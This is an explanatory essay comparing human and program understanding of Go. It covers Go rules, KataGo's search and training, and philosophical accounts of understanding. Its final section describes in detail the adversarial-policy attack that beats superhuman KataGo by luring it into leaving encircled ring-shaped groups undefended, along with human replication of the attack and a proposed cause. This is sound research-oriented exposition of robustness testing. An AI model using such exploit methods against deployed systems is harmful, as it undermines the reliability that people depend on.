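# Human and AI understanding of Go: the gaps in each and whether they can be compared

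## How Go is played and how programs learned to play it

Go is a two-player board game, invented in China more than 2,500 years ago, in which each player tries to control more of the board than the other. In 2016 a computer program beat one of the strongest players in the world, and its successors now play far better than any human. These results don't settle whether such a program understands Go, or how its grasp of the game compares with a person's. The answers depend on some details of the rules and of how the programs work.

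### The rules, starting from one capture

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, starting with Black. The grid usually has 19 by 19 lines, which makes 361 intersections. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them.

A single white stone in the middle of an otherwise empty board has four liberties, the empty points next to it along the lines (diagonal neighbours do not count). If Black places stones above, below and to the left of it, the white stone has one liberty left and is in atari. Black can then capture it by playing on that last liberty, which removes the stone from the board. But if it is White's turn, White can place a second stone there, to the right of the first. Stones of one colour that touch along a line form a group, which shares its liberties and is captured as a whole. The new stone has three empty neighbours,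 so the group has three liberties and is out of immediate danger.

The same move fails if Black has one more stone, directly above the point of escape. After extending, White has only two liberties, and Black fills one to put White in atari again. Players call this chase a ladder. It zigzags diagonally across the board to the edge, where White loses every stone in it. If another white stone is in the path, White connects to it and escapes. The right move in one corner can therefore depend on a single stone in the opposite corner.

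A group is permanently safe once it has two eyes, which are separate empty points that it encloses. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes. But a stone played in either eye would have no liberties while the group still had the other, and most rule sets forbid that kind of self-capture. A group with only one eye can be captured, because the opponent can fill all its outside liberties first and then play inside the eye as the capturing move.

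When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and neither can escape, they are in a capturing race. The player who fills the other group's liberties first wins, so players count liberties to work out who will win. In the simplest case, where the groups share no liberties, four against four favours the player whose turn it is. Five against four favours the side with five even if the other side moves first, so a player who miscounts by one can lose the whole group.

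Without a rule to prevent it, some captures could also repeat forever. If Black captures a single white stone with a stone that is left with only one liberty, White could immediately capture that stone and restore the previous position. This situation is called a ko, and the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that Black must answer, and may then retake the stone. Some rule sets use a broader rule called superko, which bars any move that recreates any earlier whole-board position.

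The game ends when both players pass. Programs generally use scoring that gives players one point for each intersection their stones occupy or surround (the surrounded intersections are territory). White also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Before counting, human players usually agree on which stones could not escape capture and remove them. The Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version on which KataGo's training rules are based, omit this step, so those stones count for their owner unless they are captured before the game ends.

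When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones before the game begins. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap in strength. Two stones are worth about 18 points, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin, the top-ranked human, won a three-game match with that head start in July 2026.

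### How a program chooses a move

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves; for chess, the figures are about 35 and 80. No computer can follow every sequence of moves to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that considered only a few moves in each position and stopped well before the end of the game to estimate the outcome. Each of these shortcuts relied on a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that are tuned on examples during training.

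The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. For AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. The value network takes a position and returns one number that estimates who will win.

The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained the network on 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself, and its errors on training and new positions were almost equal (0.226 and 0.234). The first network is a small, measurable example of a system that has the right answers without an understanding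 that carries over to new cases.

The tree search, rather than either network, compares lines of play many moves deep. It builds a branching record of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. The program starts each pass at the current position and follows the tree, picking a move at every branch, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The networks evaluate that position, and the program uses the estimate to update the average for every move along the path. Each pass is called a visit, so the number of visits is roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. When the visits ran out, AlphaGo played the move that had received the most, because an average over many visits is more reliable than a high average over three or four.

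The choice at each branch follows a formula. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo, the search picks the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V* is the average estimate so far for the positions that follow the move, *P* is the move's probability from the policy network, and *N* is the number of visits to the move; the sum runs over all the moves at that branch. The second term is a bonus that favors moves with a high probability and few visits. Suppose a branch has had 400 visits. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 300 visits gets a bonus of about 0.04, and a move with a probability of 0.1 and nine visits gets 0.22. The second move gets the next visit unless its average is worse by more than 0.18.

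By the same arithmetic, the search takes a long time to try a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely. A move without any visits has no average yet, so KataGo uses the value of the current position minus a penalty of up to 0.2, and the bonus has to make up the difference. With Wu's constants, the search needs something like 33,000 visits before it first tries a move with a probability of 1 in 1,000, assuming that the favoured moves keep looking good. For a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it needs over three million. By comparison, Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. Search therefore corrects the policy network mostly among moves to which the network already gives some weight.

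### Self-play, and what KataGo adds

AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games. Later programs learned from self-play alone, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the games. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are close to random. But the search looks further ahead than the network, so its choice of moves tends to be a little better than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the policy network to match how often the search visited each move, and the value network to predict who won. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games, and the cycle repeats.

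KataGo, which Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, went through this cycle for 19 days in its main 2019 run, playing 4.2 million games on at most 28 graphics processors. A new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. At the start of each full search, Wu mixed random noise into the policy's probabilities, with a weight of one quarter, so that the program occasionally tried moves it would otherwise neglect. The training data still came only from games between copies of one program. If their play seldom leads to a certain kind of position, the data will contain few examples of it, even though a different opponent might be able to create it easily.

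Wu's other changes aim to help the network learn more from each game. The only information a program like AlphaGo gets from a finished game is who won. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, the result does not show where the mistake was. KataGo therefore also predicts the final score and the ownership of each point, meaning which player will hold it at the end. If the other side ends up holding the corner, training can correct that specific misjudgement. Wu found that these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even at about the strength of human professionals.

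The score estimate also helps KataGo choose moves. When a program is so far behind that every move looks almost certain to lose, its estimated chance of winning no longer separates good moves from bad ones, and earlier self-play programs played extremely poorly in such positions. KataGo takes the score into account as a secondary aim, and Jane Street says this is why it can give handicap stones and still find strong moves. People who study their games with KataGo also use its score and ownership estimates, because "Black will hold this corner and lead by three points" is much closer to how players talk than a probability of winning.

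The basic operations in KataGo's network combine information from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of the board arrives only after many steps. Wu therefore added layers that summarise the whole board at once and pass the summary to every point. The developers also wrote ordinary code that works out which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder and marks them in the network's input. KataGo's competence with ladders therefore comes partly from its programmers, whereas a human beginner has to learn to read them.

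### From AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000, so the search, which ran on more than a thousand processors, had raised it from far down the list of candidate moves. Lee, who had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, called it creative. He won the fourth game with move 78, to which DeepMind gives the same odds. AlphaGo answered it badly while estimating its own winning chances at 70%, and the estimate did not collapse until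 move 87. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Wu's KataGo made this kind of training feasible for people outside the largest companies. It matched the strength of Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, and Wu published the code and the trained networks.

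By then, programs had overtaken people on the usual measure, which is winning games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reopened the comparison by describing a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings stronger than any human, mostly by capturing a large circular group that KataGo had failed to defend. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The new program lost to ordinary amateurs, so its success against KataGo must depend on something particular that KataGo gets wrong, not on playing better Go in general. These results raise the question of what a program understands if it beats everyone at the full game and still loses a position that an amateur would win. They also leave open whether the people it beats understand more of Go than it does, less, or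 something different.

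## What understanding a domain means, and what counts as a gap in it

People may agree about everything KataGo does and still disagree about whether it understands Go. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes many disputes about AI and understanding to different assumptions about what understanding requires, more than to different views of the evidence. Philosophers have proposed several such requirements, mostly with humans in mind, and the same Go player can meet some of them but not others.

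Understanding Go usually means more than knowing the rules. A beginner can learn the rules in a quarter of an hour and still be unable to tell whether a group in the corner will live, even though the rules determine the answer. Winning is not enough to show understanding either, because it depends on the opponent. Wang and colleagues' program, for example, could beat KataGo but not ordinary amateurs. A player who loses every game to a stronger opponent may still follow most of what happened.

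### Seeing what depends on what

Suppose a strong player tells a beginner that a certain corner group is dead. The beginner now knows this, but has no idea what would save the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. On his view, a person who understands a subject grasps how the pieces of information about it fit together, whereas a person can know facts one at a time. The beginner understands the corner once she sees that the group has room for only one eye, and that one more stone in the right place would make room for a second.

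Grimm (2014) argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* that what a person grasps in such a case is primarily an actual relationship between things in the world, rather than a proposition. The relationship may be causal or, more broadly, modal, meaning that it concerns what would, could or must be so if something else were different. The broader term suits Go because whether a group is dead follows from the rules and the position, and isn't caused in the way that a spark causes a fire.

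This account suggests a practical way to test understanding by changing one thing and asking again. With a ladder, the tester can add a distant white stone or move it a few lines. A player who understands how the ladder depends on that stone changes her verdict when the stone blocks the ladder's path and keeps it when the stone doesn't affect the chase.

Following every consequence of a position does not by itself give this kind of understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could report that none of its neighbours fell, and trace this back to the first push, without realising that the domino stays standing because 641 is prime. Similarly, a complete search of a Go position could show that a group is dead because every line of play ends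 in capture, but it would not supply the explanation that the group has only one eye, which also applies to thousands of other groups.

In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues, against Kvanvig and others, that understanding is a kind of knowledge. As with other knowledge, someone can be convinced that she has it and be wrong. A player's sense that she sees why a move works is therefore weak evidence that she does.

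### Explaining and doing

Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* identifies understanding with a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is true can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but new case. A Go student might follow her teacher's explanation of why a group in the corner is dead, and repeat it convincingly from memory. If the teacher then moves one stone and the student works out that the group now lives, she has done something she could not do from memory alone.

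Hills regards these abilities as a kind of know-how. Sullivan replies in *Understanding* that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of ordinary knowledge of facts rather than being practical skills. If Sullivan is right, it is easier to see how a person could understand Go well but play it badly.

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) starts from skill instead. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them and can recite them on demand, but he still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and the same would be true of any maxim added after it. Ryle concluded that people show intelligence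 directly in what they do, and that a good player can follow principles without thinking of them.

That does not make every good performance intelligent. In Ryle's example, a circus seal learns by drill to perform a trick without a fault, whereas an army recruit learns by training to read a map and to notice and correct his own mistakes. A Go player may play a standard corner sequence correctly from drill alone, and whether she knows anything more will become clear when her opponent first makes an unusual move.

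Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician, treated unspoken skill as the highest stage of learning. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) begins with a novice who applies rules to features anyone could recognise, such as the fixed value of each chess piece. The advanced beginner also recognises things that no rule defines, such as a weakened king's side. The competent player chooses a plan, which determines what matters in the position and what she can ignore. The proficient player sees at once what to aim for but must still work out how to achieve it. The expert sees both immediately.

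Dreyfus supports this with an experiment on the international master Julio Kaplan, who played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result, from only one player, shows that strong play can do without much conscious calculation, but not what takes its place. Dreyfus rejects the idea that experts retrieve stored patterns from memory, while such patterns are central to the rival theory in *Expertise and Intuition*.

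On either theory, experts may be poor at explaining themselves. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) gives the example of experienced cooks who struggle to break a familiar dish into steps for a beginner, and denies that this is a failure of skill. Dreyfus compared the novice to a computer, because the programs he had in mind followed explicit rules. A policy network that picks out a few promising moves without any search is closer to his expert. He might still have rejected this comparison, because he thought that people become experts only by caring about their successes and mistakes, which a chess machine does not do. But that is a claim about how people learn, and it doesn't rule out acquiring the same expertise in another way.

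### Competence with and without comprehension

The best-known argument that no program understands anything is John Searle's. In *The Chinese Room*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching one batch with another. By following the rules, he could give answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives one of his two main premises as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", which means that rules for handling symbols don't supply the symbols' meaning.

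In a Go version of Searle's Chinese room, a person who has never heard of the game carries out KataGo's arithmetic by hand and passes the resulting coordinates under the door. She beats a professional without knowing that there is a board. A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of person and rule book understands, even if the person does not. The original is persuasive partly because Chinese words refer to things such as rain and restaurants, with which the room has no contact. The Go version lacks this feature, because a stone does not refer to anything and the input already contains everything that decides the game.

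Another limitation of Searle's argument is that it would apply to a perfect Go program as much as to a flawed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's purpose was to show that digital computers can never understand language or think, so KataGo's losses to amateurs neither strengthen nor weaken it. Anyone who cites those losses as evidence must be using a different idea of understanding, one that a better program could satisfy.

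In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Daniel Dennett credits both Darwin and Turing with discovering "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produces intricate organisms without understanding anything, and a computer does sums without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett holds that comprehension is itself the product of many competences that lack it, so it need not begin at a sharp point.

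Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding. In Go, a system with conceptual understanding recognises an eye whatever its shape. One with state-of-the-world understanding also keeps track of which groups have eyes as the game goes on. One with principled understanding has a compact rule that connects facts about living and dead groups, instead of storing each fact separately. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in the domain and yields correct predictions without relying on luck or memorised answers.

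To compare people and programs, we need a definition of understanding that leaves consciousness aside but requires more than good results. We take understanding a domain to mean grasping how it works well enough to judge new cases, use the right concepts, and say or show why. We include "or show" because Ryle and Dreyfus describe experts who can do things they cannot explain.

### A silent professional, a fluent commentator and a perfect table

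Suppose a professional plays an excellent move and can say only that it felt right. On Hills's account, she is missing part of what it takes to understand why the move is good. But her play can still show that she grasps what the move depends on. If her opponent tries the obvious answer, she refutes it, and if someone shifts a nearby stone so that the move no longer works, she plays elsewhere. If she played the same move even after the stone was shifted, it would look more like habit.

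She could also give a false reason. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats acting successfully but inventing the explanation as one failure of understanding, and diagnosing a problem correctly but not acting effectively as another. A professional who invents a reason plays just as well, but anyone who learns from her explanation will learn something false.

The commentator, by contrast, explains other people's games clearly but plays badly. Ryle allowed that someone might know the general truths about cooking or driving well enough to teach them and still cook or drive stupidly. Perhaps the commentator reads sequences too slowly for tournament play, in which case she may understand a good deal. Or perhaps she repeats phrases she has heard about similar positions. Asking her to explain an unfamiliar position, without a game record or computer evaluation, would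 help to tell which.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on seven language models, all since superseded. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models were asked whether various examples were instances of it. They misjudged more than a quarter, and guessing would have misjudged half. They also failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an instance. A correct definition was much weaker evidence that these models could use a concept than it usually is for a person.

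Would a table that lists a perfect move for every possible position understand Go? It would never lose a game that it could have won. No one could build it, because each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows up to 3<sup>361</sup>, or about 10<sup>172</sup>, arrangements of stones. Under a superko rule, the table would need even more entries, because the legal moves depend on earlier positions.

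The usual way to expose memorisation is to test new cases. Freeborn trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of those pairs right but failed on the others, much as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply only after much more training, and its internal scores then followed the structure of the sum. Testing new cases cannot expose a complete lookup table, because no position is new to it, so any objection to the table has to concern how it produces its answers.

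Freeborn objects that a table compresses nothing. It grows with the number of cases, whereas a player who understands eyes can judge countless groups with one idea. Ryle similarly describes a man who can recite a list of road distances but cannot work out from it how far it is to a village along the way. Ryle called this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". If the board gained a line or the players changed a rule, a table of perfect moves would be no help, but someone who understood the game could start to work out what would be different.

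Compression is not quite enough either. Given unlimited time, a short program that knows the rules and searches every line of play to the end would also choose perfect moves, and it would adapt immediately to a larger board. It seems to meet Freeborn's deliberately thin criteria. But it doesn't use eyes, ladders or other ideas that connect positions, so it resembles the observer who tracks every domino. An account like Grimm's gives a reason to deny that the program understands why a group dies, even though it always identifies correctly that the group does.

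### Telling a gap from a slip

Most mistakes are weak evidence about what a player understands. Three players may misjudge a ladder for different reasons. The first knows that a stone in the far corner matters, but is tired and forgets to look. The second looks, but has ten seconds left and loses track of the zigzag after a dozen moves. The third has never realised that a distant stone can affect a ladder, and will misjudge every ladder of this type until they learn this. Only the third player has a gap, which is a class of situations that an agent misjudges systematically.

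Slips, too little calculation and gaps differ in how an agent's error rate changes with thinking time. Let *e*(*C*, *t*) be the share of positions in a class *C* that the agent misjudges after thinking for a time *t*. If the errors are slips, *e* is low at every *t*. If they come from too little calculation, *e* starts high and falls towards zero as *t* grows. If they come from a gap, *e* stays high for any *t* the agent could realistically use.

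The class of mistakes needs a description, because if a list were enough, any collection of mistakes would count as a class. The description should be shorter than the list and should help find new errors of the same kind. In Freeborn's test for memorisation, correct judgements should survive changes that do not matter. A gap produces wrong judgements that also survive these changes, such as rotating the board, swapping the colours or adding a few irrelevant stones in another corner.

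The limit on thinking time matters because Go is finite. Without a limit, search would eventually correct any mistake, so no searching program could have a gap. But KataGo's search can take millions of visits to try a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely. It is fair to call an error a gap if it persists far beyond the number of visits that a program uses in play. Whether there is a gap also depends on which agent is being discussed. If a network misses a move that the search then finds, the network has a gap, but the complete program at that number of visits does not. Similarly, a person may miss a move at first glance but find it after half an hour.

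Another sign of a gap is that the agent is confident but wrong. Strong players often know that they cannot judge a complicated fight, so they take more time or avoid it. This is a limit to their understanding, but they can plan around it. For a program with a gap, the estimated winning chances in one type of position would differ greatly from how often it goes on to win. AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol shows misplaced confidence, because the program still rated its position as winning after the move that beat it. One game cannot show that the error recurs, so on this evidence alone it is only a possible gap.

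### Four ways to be systematically wrong

Some gaps come from a missing concept. A beginner who has not learned about eyes may try to strengthen a group under attack by adding stones inside it, until she fills one of its two eyes and kills it. Thinking longer would not help, because without the concept she cannot tell a useful empty point from a useless one.

Another player has the concept, but it fails outside the cases in which she learned it. In a capturing race between two groups without eyes, each with four liberties of its own and none shared, whoever moves first wins. If the groups also share two liberties, a player who relies on the familiar count still expects the first mover to win. But once the separate liberties are gone, whichever side plays on a shared one reduces its own group to a single liberty and loses it. Neither side can attack safely, so both groups survive in a standoff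 called seki. KataGo's misjudgments of large circular groups may involve this type of failure.

A player can understand every relevant concept and still misjudge a position. Suppose she must choose between a secure corner and a line of stones facing the centre, which surrounds nothing yet but will help in later fights. She may read both sequences correctly and still always undervalue the outward-facing stones. Reading further often doesn't correct the error, because she has to stop somewhere, and she misjudges the positions where she stops. A program whose value network has the same bias has the same problem.

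Not knowing one's own limits makes the other gaps harder to correct. Dreyfus's expert relies on intuition in normal situations and calculates in unfamiliar ones, so if he doesn't notice that a situation is unfamiliar, he will play the move he would normally play. Grimm's claim that understanding is not transparent implies that such mistakes are always possible. In a program like KataGo, a policy network that gives a bad move a high probability also steers the search away from moves that might have exposed the error.

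An error may have more than one of these sources, but the distinctions matter when correcting it. A teacher can sometimes supply a missing concept in a single lesson, whereas a biased evaluation may take hundreds of games to fix.

### Whether one gap refutes understanding

Suppose a student says that two eyes make a group safe, but then calls a group with two eyes dead because it is unusually long. Her teacher would reasonably conclude that she had never understood why eyes matter, since a group's length has nothing to do with whether two eyes make it safe. People who think a single gap can refute a claim to understanding have cases like this in mind. A principle is general, so someone who abandons it when an irrelevant detail changes was probably repeating it without understanding it.

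But the teacher's inference depends on misunderstandings of a concept being few and structured, which Mancoridis and colleagues point out is true of people. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to test her. A program's misunderstandings may not follow this pattern, so Mancoridis and colleagues distrust human exams as tests of language models. A few right answers may not mean what they would in a person. People should also be cautious about wrong answers, because an error that would reveal a broad misunderstanding in a student may have a much narrower cause in a program.

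Freeborn holds that an agent understands particular properties of a system, to some degree and within some range, and that gaps mark the limits of this understanding. Kepler understood planetary orbits better than his predecessors did, although he couldn't explain why they were ellipses. A physicist who catches a ball has a tacit grasp of how it moves, but would probably miss the same throw on the moon. Freeborn expects deep learning systems to have "fractured" understanding, made up of real regularities that each hold in one region and may fail abruptly outside it. If any failure refuted understanding, few people could claim to understand anything, and even professional Go players couldn't claim to understand Go, since they have gaps too.

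Each position is right about some gaps, depending on what the gap shows about the agent's successes. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. A person who had grasped the rule "repeat the number" could not fail in that way, so the failure shows that the network lacked the rule even when its answers were correct. The physicist's missed catch on the moon doesn't show a similar lack in her catches on Earth, because those did track how balls move there.

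A gap refutes the claim that an agent has a particular concept if it shows that the agent's correct answers came from something else that usually accompanies that concept. Otherwise, it marks the limit of the agent's understanding. A Go program, for example, may judge ordinary groups correctly by their liberties and eyes, or by features that accompany them in most games. Its record of wins doesn't show which it uses. To find out, researchers can look for the concepts inside the network, or change a group's shape while keeping its liberties and eyes the same and see whether the program's judgement changes.

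## What Go programs get wrong: circular groups and other known failures

Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game in which a large group formed a closed ring, and changed the colour of one stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point. Every group kept its liberties, its eyes and its status as alive or dead, and the best next moves stayed the same. But many versions of KataGo's network, used without search, evaluated the two positions very differently because the group formed a closed ring in only one of them.

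### How KataGo loses a won game

A ring is in danger when it has enemy stones both inside and outside it and lacks two eyes. It is then in a capturing race, and its liberties are the empty points along its inner and outer edges. Its owner can usually save it easily. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a person would simply capture the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot defend itself.

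Wang and colleagues analyse a game in which KataGo played Black against an adversary, using 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human in Black's place would also have been far ahead. At move 20, White started a small group in one quarter of the board, with too little room for two eyes. By normal standards the group was dead, and KataGo's stones surrounded it. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and let Black dominate the centre.

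At move 74, White began to use the "dead" stones to help surround the black stones that enclosed them. Completing the encirclement took more than a hundred moves. Wang and colleagues suspect that Black's strength in the centre helped White, because a player who is strong in an area can safely ignore many moves there. Meanwhile, the black stones in the top left had formed a closed loop around the white group.

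Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with any of several simple moves and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of making up the loss.

In games the adversary wins, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is much too late to save the circular group. Unlike AlphaGo's overconfidence in one game against Lee Sedol, KataGo's recurs across many games in one recognisable type of position.

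### How the adversary learned to do this

Wang and colleagues did not know about this weakness when they began. They gave the adversary a network with random settings and had it play against a copy of KataGo whose network stayed fixed, so KataGo could not learn from its defeats as a person would. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

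The adversary's search also differed from the one used in self-play. A program in self-play can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary instead predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's policy network. It could run this network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because against a strong version it would have lost every game and learned little. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that used more search. The first weakness it found was a way to make KataGo pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a few lines of code and trained a second adversary. At first, it won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, only some of which were rings. These attacks failed when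 KataGo used even moderate search. With more training, the adversary settled on capturing rings and began to beat KataGo with search as well.

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting. At ten million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10%. Yet when the adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

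More search helps KataGo, but not enough. An expert on the team picked ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win, from games it had lost to an early version of the adversary. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the finished adversary while using a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits for each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The gap is therefore in the complete program, not just its network.

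Search has trouble with these positions because the value network rates them as safely won whenever a line of play stops with the ring still on the board. The search has to reach the capture, or come very close to it, before the estimate changes. The adversary seems to have learned to make the capture harder for the search to reach. In its wins against KataGo, the decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture at low visits and 8.4 moves before it at ten million visits.

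The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5% of 142. Both open-source programs learned by self-play and were playing at a superhuman level. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so many of its predictions were wrong. Even these few wins suggest that the two programs share the weakness, because the adversary plays at a novice level. Wu found more direct evidence by entering test positions into both programs by hand. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explanation of the attack for general readers, he reported that they misjudge circular groups as badly as KataGo does.

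### A person can win the same way

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, a customised KataGo unrelated to the research. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat standard KataGo and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move.

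His method was to place a small group where the program would surround it, surround the surrounding stones, and secure the capture before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his win against KataGo at 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to close its ring around that group. KataGo's mistake was treating the ring as safe over the next hundred moves or so, rather than forming it in the first place.

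Pelrine learned the trick from a set of game records, which he could not have done if the adversary had relied on an exact sequence of moves or on an arrangement of stones that looked like noise to a person. The positions that cause the error can be described briefly, and players who know the description can produce new errors of the same kind. According to Wang and colleagues, others have since used the trick to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

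### Why a ring might look safe

Wu's explanation starts with how slowly information spreads across KataGo's network. The network is convolutional, meaning each basic layer combines the numbers for a point only with those for the eight points around it, so information travels one point per layer. Other layers summarise the whole board, but those summaries alone do not show which stones belong to which group.

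A network like this could count the liberties of a long group by keeping running totals. In Wu's example, a stone with a free point to its north receives a total of three liberties from the stones to its east, adds its own, and passes a total of four to the west. Totals also travel in the other direction. If the group is a line, or branches like a tree, each total stops growing once it has come in from the tips of the branches, and the stones then have the information for a correct count. Wu points out that a ring has no tips, so the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties again on every lap unless they carry some record of where they came from.

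A toy calculation shows the effect. It illustrates the idea and is not a measurement of KataGo. Number the stones of a group in order, and let $\ell(i)$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, with each liberty touching only one stone. Let $W_t(i)$ be the total that has reached stone $i$ from its western side after $t$ steps. All totals start at zero, and each step applies the rule

$$W_{t+1}(i) = W_t(i-1) + \ell(i-1)$$

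with a matching rule for the totals from the other side. In an open chain of 24 stones with three liberties, the stone at the western end has no neighbour to its west, so its western total stays at zero. After at most 23 steps nothing changes any more. The totals from the two sides, plus a stone's own liberties, come to three for every stone in the chain.

If the 24 stones instead form a ring, such as a square with seven stones on each side, and still have three liberties, the total from each direction travels all the way round in 24 steps and reaches three. After 48 steps it reaches six. Each stone then receives six from each direction, for a count of 12, although the group has only three liberties. A player relying on that count in a capturing race would see no reason to defend.

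Stopping earlier would not solve the problem, because the network has to use the same number of steps for groups of every length and shape. After 12 steps, the count for this ring would be about right, but information from one end of a long chain would not yet have reached the other. A correct method would have to detect when a total had come back to its starting point, which is harder to learn and takes up more of the network. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no difficulty, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes appear in nearly every game.

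KataGo's developers wrote code that marks in the network's input which groups have one, two or three liberties. The three liberties in the toy example therefore stand in for some larger number that the network would have to compute itself.

The second part of Wu's explanation is that the training games contain too few examples. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and is usually reported as news. A counting method that fails on such rings still works in more than 99.9% of games, so a better method would barely improve the program's results in training. Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce examples was the main reason for the failure, even if his account of the counting was wrong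 in its details.

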